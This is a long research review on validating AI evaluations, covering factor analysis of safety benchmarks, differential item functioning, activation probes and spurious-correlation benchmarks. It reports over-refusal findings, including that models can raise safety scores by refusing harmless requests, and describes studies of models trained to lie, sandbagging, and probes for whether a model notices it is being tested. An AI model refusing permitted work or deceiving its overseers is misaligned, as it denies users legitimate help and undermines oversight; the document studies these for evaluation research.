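Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for common traits behind eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then applied factor analysis to the abilities of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

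Refusal strictness has the strongest support, because four benchmarks measure it. Models score higher on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

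This might suggest that models confuse harmful requests with harmless ones, but the correlation alone can't show it. Let s be a model's general strictness and d the difference between its log odds of refusing a harmful request and a harmless one. Its scores on the two kinds of benchmark, in log odds, are then

refusing harmful requests: d/2 + s

answering harmless requests: d/2 − s

These have the same form as the averages of forward- and reverse-keyed questionnaire items, with s replacing the trait and d/2 replacing the response bias. If s and d are unrelated across models, correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 would mean that strictness accounts for about 84% to 89% of the variance between models. So the models would differ much more in how readily they refuse than in how well they distinguish the two kinds of request.

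The models could still all distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well. Suppose d is 4 for every model and s varies from −1 to 1. The most lenient model refuses 73% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, while the strictest refuses 95% and 27%. The correlation between the two scores is −1, yet no model confuses the two kinds of request. A researcher could test whether a particular model confuses them by giving it pairs of requests that look equally alarming, only one of which is harmful.

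In the two equations, averaging the scores from one benchmark of each kind would cancel out strictness and leave d/2, which reflects how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. But five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and only one rewards answering harmless ones. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note, a model can therefore raise its average by refusing indiscriminately.

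They also show that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores makes them agree with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, raising the average correlation among the three from −0.18 to 0.78. A small selection of items then predicts the combined score better. But the reversed score gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so the result is a more consistent measure of strictness but not a better measure of safety.

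The other two factors are weaker because each rests on only two benchmarks. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, which consists of harmful requests. The two benchmarks correlate at 0.52, which could mean that both have loadings of about 0.72, or that one loading is 0.95 and the other 0.55. The factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (φ = 0.01), so the refusal benchmarks barely help to choose between these solutions. The factor's name is also doubtful, since Do-Not-Answer doesn't test truthfulness.

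Contextual harm combines AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, which concerns health. These are the only two benchmarks that the researchers scored by searching responses for particular strings, so their correlation of 0.58 may partly reflect the scoring method. For example, a model that declines in stock phrases could score higher on both than one that declines in its own words.

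Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the existence of at least two dimensions as a robust conclusion. Some of their criteria for counting factors indicated two and others three, and the factor model's overall error (RMSEA) never met the usual standard for a close fit. The three-factor division also leaves some relationships unexplained, such as the correlation of −0.56 between the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA, which belong to two almost uncorrelated factors.

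### When two abilities are barely distinguishable

HarmBench's copyright items are an example of substantial separation. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) claim on much weaker grounds that MMLU's overall score also conflates separable constructs. They analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to 14,042 questions and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in all other subjects. They drew their conclusion because this estimate was clearly below 1.

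With about 14 million answers, an analyst can reject a φ of exactly 1 even if the abilities are practically the same. By Rönkkö and Cho's standard, a φ of 0.965 is a warning that the two measures may not be distinct. Using two dimensions improved the prediction of hidden answers by only about 0.0003 in log-loss per answer, compared with 0.067 from separating HarmBench's three item types.

The practical consequences are also unclear. Of the top 50 models on the whole test, 22% were not in the top 50 on science and mathematics. But when Paquin and Jain put subjects into random groups of similar size, the figure was 22.4%. A developer choosing a model for scientific work might still prefer the science score, but the result doesn't show that grouping science and mathematics together changes the top 50 more than random grouping does.

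Paquin and Jain also found that different features of the text predicted difficulty in the two parts of the test. Questions that named more people, places or organizations for their length tended to be harder in science and mathematics, but not elsewhere. This shows that different things can make a question hard, which could happen even if a single ability determined who answered correctly.

The high correlation may largely reflect model size, like the dominant factor in Kearns's analysis, because the models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. So it also doesn't show that models merge scientific and other knowledge.

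### Questions in different languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports average DIF rates of 48.3% for MGSM and 31.8% for MMLU. About 100 open models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered the same questions in English and in translation, covering 11 languages for MGSM and seven for MMLU. The groups compared are therefore languages, not sets of models.

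A model may not be equally able in every language, so the researchers put each pair of languages on a common scale. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks changed least across languages. In MGSM, this left 187 of the 250 items to test, so the percentages describe the less stable items. If none of the anchors had DIF, the figure for the whole of MGSM would be about 36%.

Differences in discrimination could also produce false DIF, because the researchers used the Rasch model for this test. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 2 and the anchors have a discrimination of 1. The item's difficulty is 0 in both languages, but the models' average ability is 0 in English and −2 in Swahili. For an average model, the log odds of a correct answer fall from 0 in English to −4 in Swahili. The Rasch model predicts a fall of only 2, so the item appears to be harder by 2 in Swahili,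 although it works identically in both languages.

This problem would be worst in the languages where models are weakest, and it may have contributed to the high rate for Swahili. In MMLU, 69% of the tested items had DIF in Swahili, compared with 21% to 27% in each of the other five languages. Without Swahili, the average would be 24%.

The percentages show that changing the language can change what an item measures, and that equal scores in two languages may reflect success on different questions. They are not evidence of conflation, because a mistranslation, or a fact that appeared in the training data in only one language, could produce DIF by itself. Bilingual experts could check the flagged translations, and a researcher could then see whether the accurately translated items still show DIF.

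### People and chatbots

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people on a 22-item chemistry test, taken by 931 school students, and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, took each exam 20 times. For each item, the researchers matched respondents on their total score for the remaining items.

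Logistic regression flagged ten items on each exam. On the chemistry test, four favoured the chatbots and six favoured the students. For example, the chatbots answered a question about conservation of mass correctly 98% of the time, compared with 48% for the students. On a question that required interpreting a diagram of particles in solution, the chatbots were correct 48% of the time and the students 92%.

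The Mantel–Haenszel procedure flagged more items than logistic regression, and the reported directions are opposite for every item that both methods flagged. The most likely explanation is that the researchers reversed the labels for one method. On the chemistry test, the raw percentages agree with the directions from logistic regression.

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression never flagged an item on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three items that were only weakly related to the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend excluding such items.

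This check doesn't account for the dependence among the chatbots' answers. Each sample contained 60 different people, whereas the real comparison group contained six chatbots answering repeatedly. If one chatbot always misreads a diagram, 20 wrong answers come from a single source. The chatbots also formed two clusters, with the newer versions scoring much higher than the older ones. A better check would leave out each chatbot in turn and test whether the item still has DIF.

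Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots did well on questions with clear rules and worse on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. But the experts already knew which group each item favoured and didn't examine the items without DIF. Their explanation is a reasonable hypothesis that a new set of questions could test.

If that is correct, the exam score combines skills that vary separately in chatbots. Students who can apply chemical rules may usually be able to read chemical diagrams too, so one total describes them fairly well. A chatbot could get the same total while knowing the rules much better than a student and reading diagrams much worse. This is a problem for using the score to compare chatbots with students, but it doesn't imply that a chatbot confuses any concepts.

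### Families of models

Matching models on many abilities doesn't always remove DIF between groups of models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared models based on Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They matched the models on 8 to 128 estimated abilities, depending on the benchmark and the half of the data. They then estimated how much easier or harder each item was for each model family than those abilities predicted.

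To test whether the remaining differences were real, Zheng and Yang split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. Across five benchmarks, the correlation between the family effects in the two halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.59. Chance alone would give a correlation near zero, so some items consistently favour particular families.

The researchers next asked whether this affects rankings. They used one half of the data to select the half of the items with the least DIF, then scored the models in the other half of the data on those items. The overall ranking changed little. But on four benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of the pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other changed places. Random selections of the same length, with similar content and difficulty, reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark,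 WinoGrande, the low-DIF selection made no clear difference.

Family differences explain only part of the effect. Close pairs of models from the same family also changed places about ten percentage points more often with items chosen for little DIF than with randomly selected items. Choosing items with little DIF probably changed the tests' content in other ways. The size of the effect also depended on how the researchers estimated ability.

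No family had an advantage on every benchmark. Two language models labelled the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls to identify what the high-DIF items had in common. None of the ten main content categories met the criteria for a reliable difference. The cause of the DIF could be a narrower topic, the training data or an ability that the matching missed.

The cause is unknown, so there isn't enough evidence to call this conflation. A lead of less than one point can depend on which questions the test includes. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, pairs of models with close scores changed places 47% of the time, almost the 50% expected if their order were random.

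### Items that share a correct answer

Separate dimensions in benchmark results can also come from response bias. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* analyses 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The method adds a distance to the Rasch model:

logit P = θ + β − distance

Here θ is the model's overall performance and β is how easy the item is. The software places models and items on a two-dimensional map, where a model does better on items near it than on equally easy items farther away. Much the same models therefore do unexpectedly well or badly on items that are close together.

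Nearby items often had the same correct answer. The researchers measured how often each item's ten nearest neighbours within its task shared its answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.96 for yes-or-no questions and 0.89 for true-or-false questions, but 0.37 for questions with lettered options.

On a set of logic puzzles called Web of Lies, a model called BgGPT got all 122 puzzles with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the opposite. BgGPT probably answered "Yes" every time and Hebrew-Gemma "No", though their scores of 49% and 51% might suggest that both could solve about half of the puzzles. An analyst who ignored the answer key might find two factors and conclude that the models keep two kinds of reasoning apart.

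To see whether the scoring method matters, the researchers tested 18 other models on four benchmarks. When they scored an option's label, such as "B", instead of its text, items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly, by 0.06 to 0.09 on a similar scale. But a preference for certain labels wasn't the main influence on these models' choices. When the researchers changed which label belonged to each option, the models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same label only 19%.

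The researchers also estimated how much each model's tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers contributed to its BIG-Bench Hard score. Removing this contribution moved two models that differed by only 14 correct answers from 396th and 344th to 814th and 97th. The corrected ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, because items with different answers may also differ in content. In the experiment on scoring methods, the ranking from scored labels had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from a version that showed no labels. Subtracting the estimated effect of the labels reduced the correlation to 0.88.

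## How do these tests compare with probing a model's internal activations?

Every test so far uses a model's answers. A probe uses its activations, the numbers a neural network computes at each layer on the way to an answer. Invariance tests show whether a model answers as if two concepts were the same, while a probe is meant to show whether the information needed to separate them is in the model. The two methods can give different results, and a probe can also conflate concepts.

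### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish threats from other comments. The researcher runs several thousand comments through the model and records the activations for each one at a single layer and position, often the last token (a word or part of a word) before the answer. People label each comment as a threat or not. Software then fits a logistic regression:

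P(threat) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, often several thousand numbers, w lists a weight for each, and b is a constant. The product w · x is the sum of each activation times its weight. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe's score, w · x + b, measures how far a comment lies along that direction. The equation resembles the two-parameter item response model, except that the researcher can observe x but not θ.

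The researcher then tests the probe on comments that were not used to fit it. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, fitted probes to 5,000 true and false statements and tested them on another 5,000. They held out whole topics, so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing particular words. They repeated this at every layer, and accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B.

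Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

To compare two concepts, a researcher can fit a probe for each and calculate the cosine of the angle between the probes' directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. It is only a rough counterpart to φ, because scores along different directions can still correlate.

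### When answers and activations disagree

Combining the two methods gives four possible results:

| | Activations separate the concepts | Activations appear to merge them |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers separate them** | A model simulates people with distinct traits, and its internal directions for those traits are related much as the traits are in people | A model's simulated answers are similar, but the same method finds almost no matching directions |
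| **Answers merge them** | A model refuses harmful and harmless requests alike, although its activations distinguish them | At a later position in the prompt, the activations reflect only whether the model will refuse |

The lower row comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A refusal alone doesn't show whether the model has classified a request as harmful. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the request. The activations clustered by harmfulness at the end of the request. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model refused, so harmful requests that the model was about to accept clustered with harmless ones. A researcher who examined only the end of the prompt would have concluded that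 the model merges harmfulness with refusal.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects by using steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. Adding either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request, so they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

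The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't just a refusal signal, because a refusal signal should have made "No" more likely. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because that direction may just promote refusal words regardless of what the model has computed about harm.

The hidden distinction can help detect harmful prompts. On harmful prompts that use persuasion techniques, a classifier based on Qwen2's activations was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated moderation model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reported the same distinction in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, where the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of only 0.16. But that 2026 study also found that refusals depended on harm in only two of four models. In a third they depended on moral content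 more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) report a milder case, in which models' answers about different states were less distinct than their activations. Eight models rated their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity during conversations, and the researchers trained a probe for each state. Ratings of different states had an average correlation of 0.23, while the probe scores correlated at −0.10 before the rating question and 0.02 after it.

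Another check was whether each rating of a state followed the probe for that state. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the general principle that a measure of one construct should predict outcomes related to that construct better than outcomes related to another. A rating had its strongest association with its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and chance alone would give about 8. The ratings did favour their own probes slightly more than in a shuffled control. Any question, even one about the length of the last reply, moved the probe scores by about three standard deviations, so the ratings describe a different state from the one before the question.

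The upper right cell of the table needs a different interpretation. A model computes its answers from its activations, so if its answers reliably separate two concepts, its activations must separate them somewhere, and a probe that finds no separation has missed it.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, the study that simulated 272 people, shows that results can depend on how activations are analyzed. For each of 16 subscales, the researchers subtracted the average activations for low-scoring personas from those for high-scoring ones. They then compared the cosines between these directions with the correlations between the same subscales in people. The match was 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct but only 0.13 for the base version, which hasn't had instruction training, although both versions' answers reproduced the human pattern. When the researchers trained probes to predict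 people's answers from the activations, the resulting correlations matched the human ones almost equally well for the two versions, at 0.84 and 0.82, so the base version had the information in a form that the first method didn't detect.

On noisy artificial data with known correlations, the trained probes exaggerated the correlations by up to about 50%. A true correlation of 0.4 between two traits could therefore look like 0.6, so a probe can make concepts seem more merged than they are.

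A probe can also miss information because it learned from the wrong examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, whereas a probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869.

### Two concepts, one fitted probe

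The probe itself conflates concepts if their labels match in its training data. Jayabahu (2026) studied this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* using a game where the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
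| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In every example, the true bit is also the prescribed answer, so a probe trained to detect the prescribed answer would receive the same labels and end up with the same weights. More conversations with allies could not show whether the probe detects the true bit or the prescribed answer.

On rival trials, the two readings make opposite predictions. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials in which the true bit is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two in which it is 0. Of the four pairs that take one trial from each group, only one (0.6 and 0.5) has the higher score on the trial with a true bit of 1, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative trials swap, so the other three pairs count as correct and the AUROC is 0.75. The two AUROCs always sum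 to 1 because each pair counts as correct for only one reading, or as half correct for each if the scores tie.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The training had not removed the truth from the activations, since the probe's output still contained almost all the information needed to recover the true bit. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000.

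The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. In a harder version, where Gemma had to compute the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both groups stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying.

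A probe trained on conversations with allies doesn't always track the prescribed answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probe's AUROCs for truth were 0.815 and 0.969. Even within one model, the result can depend on the training conversations. For one set of instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained under those instructions scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe trained under different instructions scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes had scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies.

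The experiment by Long and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. Their label was the answer the model had been instructed to give, which under a deceptive instruction was always the opposite of the truth. A probe could predict that label by decoding the truth and reversing it, or by decoding the planned answer.

### What do published lie detectors follow?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions. They built three datasets in which truth conflicts with a feature that often accompanies it. In one example, the task was to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one, 11, in square brackets. A probe that follows compliance with instructions will rank the wrong answer as more truthful.

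The table shows how many of the nine versions scored below chance on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Feature in conflict with truth | How the dataset creates the conflict | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model becomes more likely to give one | 1 of 9 |
| A persona's belief | The model plays a character who privately believes something false | 1 of 9 |
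| Compliance with instructions | Only the false answer follows the requested format | 8 of 9 |

Eight probes scored below chance on compliance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The remaining probe scored 0.956, but it also ranked false answers above true ones in ordinary role-play, so its direction may be reversed.

The researchers trained a new probe on data that included questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, which separated truth from both compliance and likelihood. The probe scored 1.000 on all three tests. But the tests cover only the features the researchers thought of. On another model, Gemma 4, one of the older probes did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored 0.171 at distinguishing true from false answers by the same role-played character.

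### Did the model learn the concept, or did the probe?

A flexible enough probe can learn a task that has little to do with how the model organizes information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this that remains standard. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech, so a probe could learn the task only by memorizing the assignments.

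| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on a memorization task. The neural network was not meaningfully better at the real task but was much better at memorizing, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

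*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether high accuracy on the control task reflects only the probe's flexibility. The model's activations may clearly distinguish individual words, which would also make the random labels easy to learn.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapted control tasks to probes meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. These probes use the difference between average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that don't. Noël built directions the same way but with randomly permuted labels, and measured how far each direction's score was from chance at its best layer. The directions built from permuted labels reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

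Control tasks don't solve the problem of coinciding labels. Jayabahu's probe trained on allies could fail completely on random labels, and so have high selectivity, while still tracking the prescribed answer instead of the truth. The control has to test the suspected alternative explanation. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that might succeed just by detecting which step of its reasoning a model has reached. It shuffles the labels only among activations from the same step, so the control probe can use the step's position but nothing else.

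Another limitation of probing is that a model may contain information it doesn't use. Causal interventions such as steering address this, but they need controls too. When Martorell and Bianchi steered two small models, only four of the eight probe directions changed the ratings more than each of 20 random directions did.

The direction that best detects a concept may also not be the one that most affects the model's behaviour. Jayabahu instructed a version of Gemma to deceive, then steered it along directions taken from two probes. When the bit was 1, steering with the probe trained on both groups moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals between 37% and 52%, while steering with the probe trained only on allies moved it between 16% and 93%. But this steering pushed every trial the same way, so it may have favoured a particular answer instead of changing how the model used the truth.

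### DIF in a probe's scores

DIF logic applies directly to probes. The analyst matches texts on their true label and checks whether the probe's score still shifts with some other feature. If T is the target label and N the other feature, both coded 0 or 1, uniform DIF takes a simple form:

score = ν + λT + δN

A fair probe has no shift (δ = 0). If δ is positive but smaller than λ, the gap between the target classes, every positive example still scores above every negative one (ignoring noise), so the AUROC is 1 despite the DIF. Klein (2026) makes this argument in *Decodability Is Not Validity* and measures the shift as a fraction of the gap, which here is δ/λ.

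In one experiment, Klein trained probes to predict a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service. In the training data, this agreed with the reviewer's opinion of the food 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews in which a writer had changed only the opinion of the food. Among the Qwen2.5-7B probes that were as accurate as the best one according to an equivalence test, this edit shifted the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect.

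Most of this DIF came from the probes' training data. In product reviews, first-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative opinions. When Klein selected training data in which first-person wording accompanied negative opinions 90% of the time, adding or removing a first-person reference typically shifted the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap. The systematic effect largely disappeared when the training data separated first-person wording from sentiment.

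For restaurant reviews, some DIF remained even then. The directions for food and service had cosines between 0.65 and 0.83, which suggests that the models' activations partly merge the two. DIF fell when probes were chosen by how well they ranked reviews in which the opinions of food and service disagreed. When the candidates included probes with the food direction removed, the average shift for Qwen fell from 69% to 34%, while AUROC fell by only 0.007. The two language models that filtered Klein's edits often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

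Jayabahu's game shows why the analyst should also test for non-uniform DIF. Suppose a probe scores 1 when the prescribed answer is 1 and 0 otherwise. When the true bit is 1, it scores 1 with an ally and 0 with a rival. When the true bit is 0, the scores are reversed. The average difference between allies and rivals is zero, although the probe is wrong about the true bit with every rival. As with the moderation flags that cancelled out across hostility bands, the fault appears only in the product of the trait and the group.

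The true label comes from outside the probe, so the analyst needs no anchor items. But a probe trained and tested on biased labels can reproduce the bias without showing any differential item functioning (DIF).

Comparing probe scores between models raises the same problem as comparing questionnaire averages without invariance. Noël gave four Qwen2.5 models the same tasks with 36 combinations of wording for the test and non-test prompts. Scores rose with model size under one combination (r = 0.94) and fell under another (r = −0.82). Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Most of the rest depended on how each model responded to each wording, so adding tasks would hardly help, but averaging over more wordings would.

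### Access, cost, data and the claims each method supports

| | Invariance tests on answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The ability to query the model | The model's internal activations |
| Main cost | Collecting answers, and often human reference data | Labelling examples and running the model on suitable hardware |
| Data | Many respondents, with several items per construct | Examples in which the concept varies separately from its likely substitutes |
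| Claim supported | The answers do or don't treat two concepts alike | A probe can recover the distinction at a particular layer and position |
| Claim not supported | The model lacks the distinction internally | The model uses the distinction when it answers |

For many commercial models, only the developer can use probes, because outsiders can't see the activations. When the weights are public, the analysis can require little computing power. Noël's main results, from ten models with at most 7 billion parameters, took about six hours on one consumer graphics processor.

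The amount of data varies widely within both methods. The BIG-Bench Hard analysis in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* used nearly 7.8 million answers, but a test of one moderation model might need only a few hundred comments. Martorell and Bianchi built each probe from responses to 20 to 24 questions, far fewer than the 5,000 statements that Long and colleagues used. For either method, the number of examples matters less than whether they separate the concepts.

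When a moderation model's insult and threat scores fail an invariance test, probing its activations can help the developer choose a fix. If a well-controlled probe separates insults from threats, the developer can try changing the instructions or the final stage of training so that the scores reflect the distinction. If probes fail at every layer and position, even when trained on examples that separate the two concepts, the model may need new training data to learn the distinction.

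## How do these tests compare with benchmarks for spurious correlations?

Like a badly trained probe, a classifier may learn the wrong feature if two features nearly always occur together in its training data. Machine-learning researchers call a pattern a spurious correlation if it predicts the correct label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) gives the example of chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of the scanner and failed at new hospitals. It also includes the finding by Sap and colleagues that hate-speech classifiers respond to dialect. Spurious correlations can therefore involve group membership, and the benchmarks for them are the closest that machine learning has come to routine DIF testing.

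### Waterbirds, CelebA and the worst group

The best-known benchmark is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Its images show a waterbird or a landbird pasted onto a water or land background. In the training images, waterbirds usually appear on water, so a classifier can do well by using the background. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has a similar correlation. The classifier must decide whether a person has blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men.

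The invented results below show how a classifier's average accuracy can hide this problem.

| True label | Background | Images | Correct | Classified as waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 4,500 | 98% | 98% |
| Waterbird | Land | 500 | 70% | 70% |
| Landbird | Water | 500 | 65% | 35% |
| Landbird | Land | 4,500 | 97% | 3% |

The classifier is right about 9,450 of the 10,000 images, or 94.5%. But nine in ten images come from the two common combinations. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any combination of label and background, here 65%. (Benchmark researchers call each combination a group, but "cell" avoids confusion with groups such as dialects.)

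Real classifiers had gaps like this. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that, with standard training, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 98.1% but worst-group accuracy was 70.7%. On CelebA, average accuracy was 95.3% but worst-group accuracy was 44.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

Worst-group accuracy is easy to overinterpret, because even a classifier that is equally accurate on every group will score lower on some of them by chance. With eight groups of 100 images and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the lowest observed accuracy will be about 74% on average. A low worst-group accuracy also doesn't show that the classifier relies on the background. For example, a classifier that recognizes 98% of waterbirds and 65% of landbirds on either background has a worst-group accuracy of 65% only because it tends to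 answer "waterbird".

### One notation for both traditions

To isolate the effect of the background, the analyst has to compare cells with the same true label. Fairness researchers call the corresponding requirement separation, or equalized odds:

D ⊥ G | Y

D is the classifier's decision, G is the group or background, Y is the true label, and ⊥ means "is independent of". For a yes-or-no decision, the condition requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. The classifier in the example fails it because the rates differ by 28 percentage points among waterbirds (98% against 70%) and by 32 among landbirds (35% against 3%).

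An item has no DIF if

X ⊥ G | θ

where X is the answer to the item. Hutchinson and Mitchell write Y in both conditions, which brings out how similar they are. They also trace equalized odds to Petersen and Novick, who considered the same requirement for educational tests in 1976, 40 years before machine-learning researchers proposed it under that name. The difference is that Y is a label someone has recorded, whereas the analyst has to estimate θ. A benchmark therefore needs trustworthy labels and a nuisance feature, such as the background, that someone has named in advance. DIF analysis can do without the labels, but any error in the estimated trait carries over into its results.

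When the labels are trustworthy, the DIF procedures work unchanged. If the analyst matches images on their true label and treats the background as the group, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio for the answer "waterbird" is about 19. That is 6.9 on the ETS scale, far above the 1.5 threshold for the most serious category. The DIF test and the benchmark agree because both compare the same four combinations of label and background.

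The same problem can still look serious by the odds ratio and minor by worst-group accuracy. Suppose a better classifier is right 98% of the time when the background fits the bird and 95% when it doesn't. Its worst-group accuracy of 95% looks harmless, but the odds ratio is 2.6, or 2.2 on the ETS scale, which would still be large DIF. Both descriptions are accurate. The odds ratio is more sensitive to a cue that rarely changes the decision, while worst-group accuracy shows how often the classifier is right in the group where it does worst.

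Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, adapted DIF methods to algorithms. They match people on a "fair attribute", meaning whatever should affect the decision, and call any remaining group difference differential algorithmic functioning. If the analyst matches people on the true label, the same procedures test equalized odds.

Suk and Han trained a model on data from 11,532 American children to recommend which kindergarten pupils should repeat the year. The fair attribute was a single factor estimated from six test scores. At every predicted-probability threshold they tried, the model recommended repetition at different rates by sex, race, ethnicity and poverty. After matching, they still found differences in most tests at thresholds of 0.40 or lower, but generally not at higher ones. They conclude that a higher threshold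 can make the algorithm fair in this sense. But a higher threshold also selects fewer children, which reduces the tests' power, so they would need an equivalence test to support this conclusion.

### When the two methods give different verdicts

Equalized odds can fail without any DIF when a binary label is applied to a construct that comes in degrees. In a hypothetical dataset, people rate the hostility of comments from 1 to 4 and label levels 3 and 4 as hateful. A moderation model flags 60% of comments at level 3 and 90% at level 4, whatever the dialect. In dialect A, half of the hateful comments are at each level, so the model flags 75% of them. In dialect B, four-fifths are at level 3, so it flags only 66%. The model treats equally hostile comments alike, and the gap arises only because the hateful comments in dialect A are more hostile on average.

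A coarse label can also hide DIF. If hateful comments in both dialects are split evenly between levels 3 and 4, and the model flags 70% at level 3 and 80% at level 4 in dialect B, the overall rate is 75% in each dialect. But the model is stricter with dialect B at one level and more lenient at the other. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* avoids this problem by defining a model as biased if its predicted scores differ between groups that have the same true level of the construct.

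Some constructs have no correct answers to use as labels, so worst-group accuracy is undefined for them. A model's reply to "I worry about things", for example, is neither right nor wrong. DIF analysis can still compare the replies of simulated men and women with the same estimated neuroticism, if the analyst has items to trust as anchors.

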